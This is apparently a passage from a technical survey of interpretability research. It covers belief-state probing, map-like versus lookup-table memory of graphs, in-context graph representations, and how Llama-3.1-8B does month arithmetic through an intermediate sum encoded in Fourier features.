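High probe accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned to represent beliefs about a source's hidden state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), transformers made nearly ideal predictions on three sets of hidden Markov sources. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 on the easy set, 0.85 on the medium set and 0.78 on the hard set. But the same kind of probe worked about as well on an untrained transformer, and a baseline that used only the last four tokens matched or beat the trained representations.

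In the two-state source, recent tokens determine much of the belief, which is why a short history can do so well. After four 1s in a row, $b$ lies between 0.857 and 0.872 whatever came before. After "1 0 1 0" the range is wider, from 0.27 to 0.48. Even random weights pass some information about recent tokens to the last position, where a probe can combine it. Training did add something in the Mess3 experiment, since the error of the fit fell as training progressed.

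The 2024 study of Mess3 did not include interventions, which are needed to test whether the network uses what it represents. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies the same trained network and argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that fail this test.

Some interventions succeed. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on two artificial processes that respond to each other's outputs. In their main example, they replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence, which closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one implied by the new belief. This kind of patching did not work well on other processes in the study.

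In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained language models on 40 hidden Markov sources, using prompts of 20,000 letters. Probes at the best layer recovered beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Patching and steering within the belief subspace kept predictions about as accurate as usual, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. However, their main example, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five tokens. In most cases, a separate readout fitted to the models' internal vectors predicted better than the models' own outputs, so the models did not use all the information in those vectors.

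*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found a clearer case of unused information. Probes easily recovered bigram statistics (how often one token follows another) from a language model's representations. But in the setting where beliefs mattered most, patching these statistics had essentially no effect on the output, while patching the belief changed it. Of the candidates in the study, a "soft n-gram", which summarizes short runs of tokens, gave the best patching results across settings. This fits the results for Qwen and suggests that pretrained models rely on an approximation from recent tokens more than on the exact belief.

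## Graphs: relations learned in training and relations learned from a prompt

A graph is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. In a rail network, for example, the nodes are stations. A language model can learn a graph during training, which stores the edges in its weights, or from a prompt, which can change only its representations. Map-like arrangements of the nodes appear in both cases. A map learned in training helps a model find routes it has never seen, but models make surprisingly little use of a map learned from a prompt.

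### Lookup tables and maps

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways for a network to memorise a graph. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, such as random vectors that are nearly orthogonal, and a separate weight matrix $W$ works as a lookup table. If node $u$ has the embedding $\Phi(u)$, the model's score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ is

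$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{\text{edges }(s,t)} \Phi(s)\,\Phi(t)^\top$$

With orthogonal embeddings of length one, the score is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The table contains only the edges.

In geometric memory, the positions of the embeddings encode the graph. The score for nodes $u$ and $v$ is the inner product of their embeddings, $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so nodes that are close in the graph need embeddings with a high score.

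Take four nodes in a row, a–b–c–d. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 1.618, 0.618, −0.618 and −1.618. The top two eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue as for word embeddings, give the positions:

- a = (0.473, 0.473)
- b = (0.765, 0.292)
- c = (0.765, −0.292)
- d = (0.473, −0.473)

| Pair | Steps apart | Score from the lookup table | Inner product of positions |
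|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| a and c | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| a and d | 3 | 0 | 0 |

No training example contains both a and c, yet the positions show that a is closer to c than to d. This information comes from the compression, because with all four eigenvectors the products would reproduce the adjacency matrix exactly, and the entry for a and c would be 0.

The compression also has a drawback, because a model that treats 0.22 as a weak link adds an edge that is not in the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage may cause such false associations and may also make it harder to edit one fact without disturbing others.

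### Finding paths that the model has never seen

Their main experiment adapts a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to make models trained on next-token prediction fail. A path-star graph has one central node with many separate paths of equal length leading out from it. The model is given the name of a leaf, the last node on a path, and has to write out the path from the centre to that leaf.

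The hard part is choosing the first node after the centre. From there, only one node can come next at each step. One way to find the first node is to trace the path back from the leaf, one edge at a time, but the model has to do this internally before it writes anything.

The training data contained every edge of one fixed graph as a two-token sequence in each direction, along with the complete paths for 75% of the leaves. The researchers tested the model on the other 25%, so the model had seen each edge of a test path separately but never the whole path.

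The graphs had 5,000 or 10,000 paths, so a random choice of path would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. On graphs with up to about 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch predicted unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. Accuracy also reached 100% in the best case when the researchers trained the model on only the first node of each path, so the model didn't need hints from the later nodes. Mamba, a network design without attention, gave similar results.

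It is hard to see how a model could learn this from a lookup table. Suppose the first node is four steps back from the leaf. A model that has learned to look up two of those steps still predicts the first node no better than chance, so training doesn't reward its partial progress. The time needed to find the right sequence of lookups should therefore grow exponentially with the length of the path.

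Noroozizadeh and colleagues present this as an intuition, because the existing theorems mostly show only that some task in a large class is hard. They also tested it by freezing the node embeddings at their random starting values, which prevents a map from forming in them. The model with frozen embeddings still failed after 50,000 passes through the training data, while the ordinary model had improved after about 2,000.

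A model with a map can solve the problem in one step, by comparing the leaf with each of the centre's neighbours and picking the one with the largest inner product. For example, a star with only two paths of three nodes each is a row of seven nodes with the centre in the middle. If we again use the top two eigenvectors, the inner product of a leaf with the first node on its own path is 0.34, and with the first node on the other path it is −0.01. In the large trained models, the embedding of each leaf was also closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths.

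The evidence that the model uses these positions is indirect. Freezing the embeddings removes both the map and the ability, but it also leaves the model with fewer trainable weights. A more direct test would be to move a leaf's embedding into another path's cluster and check whether the model outputs that path's first node.

The result also depends on details of the training data. On the large graphs, a model that learned each edge only in the outward direction struggled even to trace paths back to the centre. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a model trained to recall B from A can't recall A from B. In a harder graph, where every node after the centre splits into two branches, accuracy stayed above chance but was much lower when the test branches shared nothing with the training paths than when they overlapped.

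### Why a map and not a table?

Both kinds of memory fit the edges perfectly, so the training objective doesn't favour either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried several obvious explanations for why the map appears and found none sufficient.

The clusters also appeared in models trained only on edges, so the path-finding examples were not needed to form them. After further training on some of the paths, these models briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before the accuracy collapsed.

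Limited storage capacity doesn't explain it either. According to earlier theoretical work that the researchers cite, a layer of width $m$ with enough weights can store roughly $m^2$ associations. For a width of 384, this is about 147,000, while the graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 edges, counting both directions. The researchers also showed directly, on graphs of around 15 nodes, that the same network could memorise every edge with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer.

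A lookup table is also quick to learn. In a small path-star graph, learning the table took two training steps, while learning a map took about 100. The two runs aren't quite comparable, because the table run used frozen embeddings and a learning rate too high for a map to form, but the result does show that training can easily reach the table.

Simplicity is another possible explanation, but it seems to fit words better than path-star graphs. Training often settles on the shortest description of the data, and a few attributes can summarise a huge number of word co-occurrences. The edges of a path-star graph can't be summarised this way because they are arbitrary, so none can be predicted from the others. A table grows with the number of edges and a map with the number of nodes, and a path-star graph has almost equal numbers of each. By the paper's rough formulas, a graph with 10,000 paths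 and 50,000 nodes takes about 0.8 million bits as a table and 1.7 million bits as a map.

These arguments rule out simple versions of each explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the map might still be simpler by a subtler measure, such as how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly.

The starting values of the embeddings also affect whether a network learns a map or a lookup table. In experiments on a ring of nodes, small starting embeddings consistently led to a map, even without a penalty on large weights. With starting values 50 times larger and a low learning rate, the same network learned a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate, a penalty on large weights, or randomly switching off parts of the network during training restored the map. The word2vec theory's prediction that the leading components appear first also assumes small starting vectors. Small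 starting values are probably part of the reason maps form, but they don't explain why a network that can quickly build a table goes on to build a map.

### What the two-layer model explains

To study how a map forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the table. They used a version of Node2Vec, a method that gives each node in a graph a vector by training it to predict nearby nodes. Their version has one embedding per node and no other weights, and applies softmax to the inner products. Let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. Each training step then changes it by

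$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A - P) + (D^{-1}A - P)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and $D^{-1}A$ contains the true probabilities, which are equal for all neighbours of a node. $P$ contains the model's probabilities.

In this account, each node at first predicts mainly itself, so $P$ is close to the identity matrix and almost all eigenvalues of $C$ are negative. Multiplying by $C$ then shrinks the embeddings along nearly every eigenvector, and fastest along those that vary most sharply from node to node. As neighbours' embeddings become more alike, $P$ spreads out over the neighbours, and the eigenvalues of $C$ rise towards zero. The eigenvalues for eigenvectors that vary smoothly over the graph reach zero first, so the embeddings stop shrinking along those eigenvectors, while their components along the others keep shrinking towards zero.

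For a ring or a grid, only two components remained at the end of training, even though the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. Earlier theories explained this result by assuming a limit on the dimensions, a penalty on the weights, early stopping or training on distant pairs. Here, longer training makes the selection of these components stronger. The explanation combines measurements with a partial proof, and exactly where training ends up is still an open problem.

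A model whose map contains only smooth components can wrongly predict that a node follows itself. In the row a–b–c–d, the inner product of b with itself is 0.67, higher than with a or c, so the model would predict that b follows b. Deeper models can correct this by using eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue gives the four nodes the values 0.37, −0.60, 0.60 and −0.37, which change sign at every step. Plots of such embeddings zigzag, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. When the researchers added an edge from each node to itself, the correction became unnecessary and the zigzag mostly disappeared.

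We can't use the two-layer model to explain why a deep model learns a map instead of an ordinary lookup table, because the two-layer model has no middle layer in which to store such a table. The maps were visibly less tidy in transformers than in Node2Vec, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of memory. They don't know the proportions, or which properties of a graph change them. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to facts in ordinary text. Tests of whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, such as a person's birthplace and that place's calling code, have given mixed results.

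### A grid of words in a prompt

In the second experiment, the model learns the graph from a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a long list of words by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

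For each word, the researchers averaged its representations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the first two principal components. With enough context, the plot reproduced the grid. A ring of words and a hexagonal lattice gave similar results. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

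The old arrangement can remain alongside the new one. When the researchers arranged the seven weekdays in a shuffled order around a ring, the first two principal components still showed the usual weekday order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to continue the shuffled sequence.

To measure how well representations $h_i$ fit a graph, Park and colleagues use the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

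$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

A low energy means that neighbours in the graph are close together in the model. The energy is also zero if all the representations are identical, so it helps to divide it by the same sum over all pairs. This gives 0.21 for the positions of a, b, c and d above, compared with 0.5 for four equally spaced vectors.

As the prompt got longer, the energy fell to its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues also prove that if representations minimise the energy without collapsing, their leading principal components are the smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the graph. In Llama, the first two components matched these eigenvectors with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the lattice. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that the model does something like energy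 minimisation as it processes the prompt.

A simpler process would also produce this picture, so it doesn't establish that the model has searched for the structure of the graph. Suppose the words in a ring start with unrelated vectors, and attention adds part of the previous word's vector to each word's own. Averaged over many visits, each word's representation is then its own vector plus a share of its two neighbours' vectors. As with the months, the principal components of these averages are waves, and plotting the words along the strongest pair gives a circle.

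Park and colleagues tested whether the first few components affect the output. They changed the coordinates of the prompt's last word along those components to match the average for another word. If the model uses the map, it should then name a neighbour of that other word. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top prediction was such a neighbour.

| Change to the representation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
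|---|---|---|---|
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The map therefore affects the model's behaviour during the walk, although the components account for only part of that behaviour. Park and colleagues describe the test as preliminary.

The model could predict the next word fairly well without a map of the graph, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Some attention heads, called induction heads, support this copying. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) disabled such heads in language models built in different ways. This worsened predictions of later tokens, especially in models that reuse layers during training or repeat them when run.

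Park and colleagues argue against simple copying because the model's accuracy doesn't rise as it would if the model could name each word after it had appeared once or twice. This rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, but not copying that improves gradually with more examples.

### Using the map for something else

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ask whether models can use these maps outside the walk. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert otherwise. It is flexibly deployable if it also plays such a role in contexts other than the one that produced it. A map can therefore be deployable during the walk and inert afterwards.

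The experiments used OLMo-2-13b and three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The words lay on lines or square grids of 16 or 25 positions. The two measures were the Dirichlet energy and the distance correlation, which is the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the line or grid. The distance correlation is 0.91 for the positions of a, b, c and d. Both measures generally improved as the prompt got longer, although in some models the map formed early and later deteriorated.

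Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model could just continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even though the maps were about equally good in both and, if anything, slightly better in the second. A longer walk of 1,500 words didn't help.

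The delay adds a second difficulty because the model must find the last word of the walk again before it can look for a neighbour. This should add little difficulty for a model with a usable map.

In the second test, called adaptive world modelling, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples, usually ten, of a rule such as mapping each word to the word two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words were arbitrary, it could do this reliably only by using their positions on the grid.

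All four open models did badly. Their best results, about 40%, came on the 4-by-4 grid with rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the query in the walk would score 33%.

The two-step result is also less impressive than it looks. Only eight words on that grid have a word two places below them, and the prompt showed six of the eight pairs. Those six pairs use 12 of the 16 words, which leaves the query and three others. A model that picked one of those three at random would be right a third of the time, without knowing anything about the grid.

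The models might also have failed because they couldn't infer the rule. But when Lepori and colleagues used a prompt that listed every word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The models might also not have connected the examples with the walk, but accuracy stayed low even when the prompt began with three complete tasks on the same grid.

A measurement inside the models suggests a more specific reason, which is that the map didn't fully carry over from the walk to the examples of the rule, where the model needed it. The words' representations fitted the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Averaging over neighbouring words would have this effect, because each word in the examples stands next to a word from elsewhere on the grid.

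Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they struggled either to recover the grid from the walk or to use it. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they mentioned a grid of the right size in most cases. This test was lenient because they didn't have to place any word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid made them more accurate on the rules, but not perfect.

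Writing out more steps didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually got worse when the researchers cut its reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum it allows, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved considerably with no written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its internal representations instead of faulty written reasoning, but they couldn't inspect those representations.

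### Why one map is more useful than the other

The two experiments differ partly in how much practice the models had. The path-star model had trained on thousands of complete paths through one fixed graph, so it had been trained to use its representation of that graph. The language models had to use a representation of a new graph after a handful of examples. Even the path-star models that had learned only the edges needed further training on paths before they could find new paths.

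However, training on many prompts isn't enough on its own. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's original version of the path-star task, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph, and the model trains on many such prompts. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated this version, transformers still chose paths at random on graphs with at most 20 paths. The same kind of network succeeded with 10,000 paths when it could store the graph in its weights.

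The location of the map probably matters too. A map in the embeddings is available to every layer whenever a node's name appears. In Llama, the map from the prompt is clearest in late layers, such as layer 26 of 32, and only at the words of the walk. When one of those words appears again, it starts from its ordinary embedding, and few layers remain to use the map once it becomes available. Lepori and colleagues suggest that targeted training, or an intervention that passes the map back to earlier layers, might partly solve the problem.

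## Month arithmetic: a circle that the model does not calculate with

To answer the question "What month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and then convert 14 into February. Language models also represent the months as a circle, on which a person could find the answer by starting at August and moving halfway round, but Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to calculate this way.

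### Adding by rotation

The idea that models rotate around a circle comes from research on small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the networks that generalised to new sums arranged the numbers on circles. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how such a network could add two numbers by adding their angles, a method later called the Clock algorithm.

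To apply it to months, give month number $m$ an angle of $30m$ degrees. August is then at 240°, and a step of six months is 180°. The standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give

$$\cos(240° + 180°) = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$

$$\sin(240° + 180°) = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$$

This is the point at 60°, which is February. Passing December takes no extra work, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.

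A network can also use the same circle by finding the midpoint between the two inputs and doubling its angle. For August plus six, the inputs are at 240° and 180°, so the midpoint lies in the direction 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is 60° after removing a full turn, the angle for February. For January plus one, both inputs are at 30°, so the midpoint is too, and doubling its angle also gives February. Some small transformers use a method of this kind, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from half the summed angle. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show which calculation a network performs, even if the network has only one layer.

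### Changing the month on the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in full-sized language models, using prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered only 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, although it also represents the months in a circle.

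The researchers fitted a probe that mapped the representation at the starting month's token to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to a different month and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole representation from a prompt about the other month. The circle's two coordinates therefore contain nearly all the information about the starting month that later layers use. The researchers also tested points inside and outside the circle for weekdays in Mistral, and the results suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

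However, this experiment changes an input to the calculation, not the calculation itself. Moving August to May will change the answer in the same way whether the model rotates around the circle or only uses the circle to recognise the month, then looks up its number and adds.

Engels and colleagues also examined the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could predict. The remainder formed a clear circle, with the answers in weekday order. They took this as a sign that the model may use the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but did not test whether it does.

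### Finding the layer that adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, and gave it ordinary sums such as "6+8=". The model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly when the step was at most one full cycle. Accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71% when steps of up to two cycles were included.

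Accuracy depended strongly on the sum of the starting number and the step. In the table, January and Monday are 1 and midnight is 0.

| Task | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If the model added months by rotating around a circle, it would answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". Its lower accuracy when the month's number and the months added have a larger sum suggests that it treats January as the start of a sequence. However, larger sums also tend to involve adding more months, which may be harder for other reasons.

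To find where the model combines the month and the step, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This is a form of patching in which an optimisation procedure chooses which part of the representation to replace. The researchers first write down the quantities that they expect the model to use, here the starting month, the step and the answer. For each quantity, the procedure looks for a subspace of the representation that holds it. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, the patched representation is

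$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from another prompt. Suppose that the original is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". If $R$ holds the starting month, the patch should replace April with October, and the model should answer December. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, to make such predictions come true as often as possible. The researchers then test $R$ on new pairs of prompts.

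The best subspaces for months had eight dimensions out of 4,096. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, patching changed the starting month as predicted in 93% of test pairs and the step in 98%. Just after that block, patching the starting month succeeded less often, by about 80 percentage points, but patching could now replace the answer 85% of the time. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums pointed to the same block.

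The procedure searches for directions that change the output, so it can find ones the model doesn't normally use. Four separate searches agreed, which makes this less likely here.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle at the last token, but could not reliably find the answers on one until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the month and the step. The starting months formed a circle at their own token throughout. Not finding the answer circle earlier is weak evidence by itself, because the probes searched only the first five principal components. Engels and colleagues had found no obvious answer circle in Mistral's leading components either, until they subtracted the effects of the inputs.

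### From 14 to February

Patching between month questions and ordinary sums gives stronger evidence. A model that adds first would have 14 as an intermediate result, whereas a model that rotated around a circle of twelve months would lose the difference between 14 and 2, because they are the same point on the circle.

Feucht and colleagues patched the layer 18 representation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, replacing only the subspaces that hold the answers to the two tasks. The model then tended to output 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on the sum, and the patch never made the model name a month.

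The reverse patch also worked, with "6+8=" patched into a month question making the model answer February. On month questions, such patches succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers equivalent questions without intervention. The success rate at layer 18 was at least 40% for all three kinds of question.

These patches also help explain the model's mistakes. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its representation of the question into an ordinary sum can still make it output the correct total of 30. Among the month questions the model got wrong, the patch produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of the errors therefore arise after the addition, when the model has to turn a number larger than 12 into a month.

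### Numbers as a helix

The number 14 has its own geometry inside the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the representation of a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

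with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's representation space. Each pair of a cosine and a sine is a Fourier feature, which puts the number on a circle that repeats after $T$ steps. A single circle together with the linear term $a$ makes a helix, like a spiral staircase that rises by the same height at every step.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted a helix approximation of a number's representation while the model was working on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full representation and 3.1 for a polynomial approximation. Without the linear term, the helix still raised it by 6.8, so most of the effect comes from the circles. The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication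 by 1.5, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama. The researchers also could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so it remains a hypothesis that the models use the trigonometric formulas.

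Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of Fourier features in Llama's month questions. Their probes, trained on ordinary sums, recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to month questions at layer 18, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 again showed circles, even though none of these periods is natural for months. The table gives the angles that represent a few numbers.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 |
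|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 14° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 29° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 101° |
| 114 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 101° |

Several periods are useful because each has a different weakness. With period 100, the angles for 13 and 14 differ by only 3.6°, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart, but with period 2 they are on opposite sides of the circle. Period 20 separates 4 from 14, which have the same angle with periods 2, 5 and 10.

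The researchers also used these probes to change the model's answers. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they changed the angles in the representation to those for 6, which should make the model answer June instead of July. On average, such changes produced the intended answers for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes came only from ordinary sums. Llama may therefore add by rotation after all, but on circles that suit decimal numbers rather than on the circle of the year.

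### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition in layer 18 depends largely on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward block. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons whose output points strongly into the subspace for the answer. They found 28 for ordinary sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours, were among the 28 for ordinary sums.

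Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 81% to 37% on month questions with steps of up to a year, and from 95% to 24% on ordinary sums. When the researchers instead set all the other neurons in the block to zero, accuracy was still 78% on months and 86% on sums. The model can evidently answer some month questions without the 28 neurons, since 37% is well above the roughly 8% expected from guessing.

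Each neuron belongs to a group with one of the six periods. A neuron with period 10, for instance, responds the same way to sums that differ by 10, and its output lies in the plane of the circle with that period. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct angle for the sum. Two neurons with period 2 track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only these two to zero made the model less certain, shifting probability from the correct month to the months on either side.

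The design of Llama's feed-forward blocks may make such addition easier. Each neuron takes two readings of the incoming vector, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies it by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading mainly reflects the starting hour and the other mainly reflects the step. For example, one neuron's first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is active for steps of one, six, eleven and so on. This resembles the Clock formulas, which multiply a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. The resemblance is incomplete because in ordinary sums both readings of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

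### What remains unexplained

When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and for some questions the model gave the answer that was 100 too high. Every period they identified divides 100, so the Fourier features for 14 and 114 are identical. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in month questions because the sums are always small. The patch may therefore lack information that an ordinary sum needs.

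The steering results are harder to interpret. To move the answer reliably, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. Even then, steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the Fourier features at layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. The patching experiments are better evidence for the intermediate sum because they insert values from real prompts instead of artificially enlarged values.

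Weekdays fit this account less well than months do. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into ordinary sums, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. These two numberings still disagree if the model ignores the tens digit. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the researchers don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

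They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. This step may be difficult because the features for 14 resemble those for 4 more than those for 2. The model does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12, so it can't simply be using a general skill at modular arithmetic.

The results cover only one model and questions that count forwards. Accuracy also depends heavily on wording. When the question was when a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy on months was only 19%. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered it to 13%, but a model that fails so often may not be using the same method throughout.

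### Shapes that come from another quantity

A circle for one quantity may also be a by-product of how the model represents another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. If a model represents the 21, a probe for the last digit may find a circle even if the model has no separate representation of that digit.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They studied ordinary addition and multiplication, not months, and looked only at the last token of the prompt. For each quantity, they asked whether a probe could recover it, what shape its values formed, whether that shape belonged to the quantity or was inherited, and whether the shape affected the answer. They counted a shape as inherited unless the evidence for it became stronger when they removed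 the directions associated with related quantities.

Their results refine the helix account. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles). The ribbon usually fitted better for quantities that span the whole two-digit range, such as the sum, while the torus often fitted better for last digits.

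Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing method, 81% had an inherited shape, and only 46 passed all four tests. This number is low partly because the test is strict. The last digit in the multiplication example is fully determined by the product of the two final digits, so its shape should count as inherited even if the model uses it. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the others (42% versus 41%).

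Removing the shape's directions reduced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, while removing the whole subspace the probe found reduced it by 12.6. For addition in Llama, the reductions were only 2.0 and 6.3 points. So a shape can fit the representations well but account for only part of what the model uses. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the circles in month questions belong to the sum or come from related quantities, but their patches show that the model's answer depends on the sum.

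### The role of the circle of months

Feucht and colleagues' findings limit those of Engels and colleagues more than they contradict them. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the starting month's token, but the addition happens at the end of the prompt. Llama can therefore use the circle to identify August without rotating around it. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the same model fit this reading, since its circle of weekdays behaved much like seven separate labels.

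Changing the circle changes the model's answer. However, the evidence from Llama counts against the suggestion that models do calendar arithmetic by applying the Clock or Pizza algorithm to the circle itself.

Mistral may still calculate by rotation. Its circle of answers in layer 25 could come from a rotation, or it could appear when the model converts a finished sum back into a weekday, as seems to happen in Llama. Patching Mistral's representation of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum would help decide between the two. The output should be 14 if Mistral adds as Llama does, whereas a rotation around the months would make 14 indistinguishable from 2.

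## Line breaks: a curve that the model does calculate with

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a line of text as a point on a curve. Attention heads rotate this curve to work out how much room is left on the line, so the model calculates with it, unlike Llama's circle of months. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced the process from the token embeddings to the predicted line break in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

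### The task

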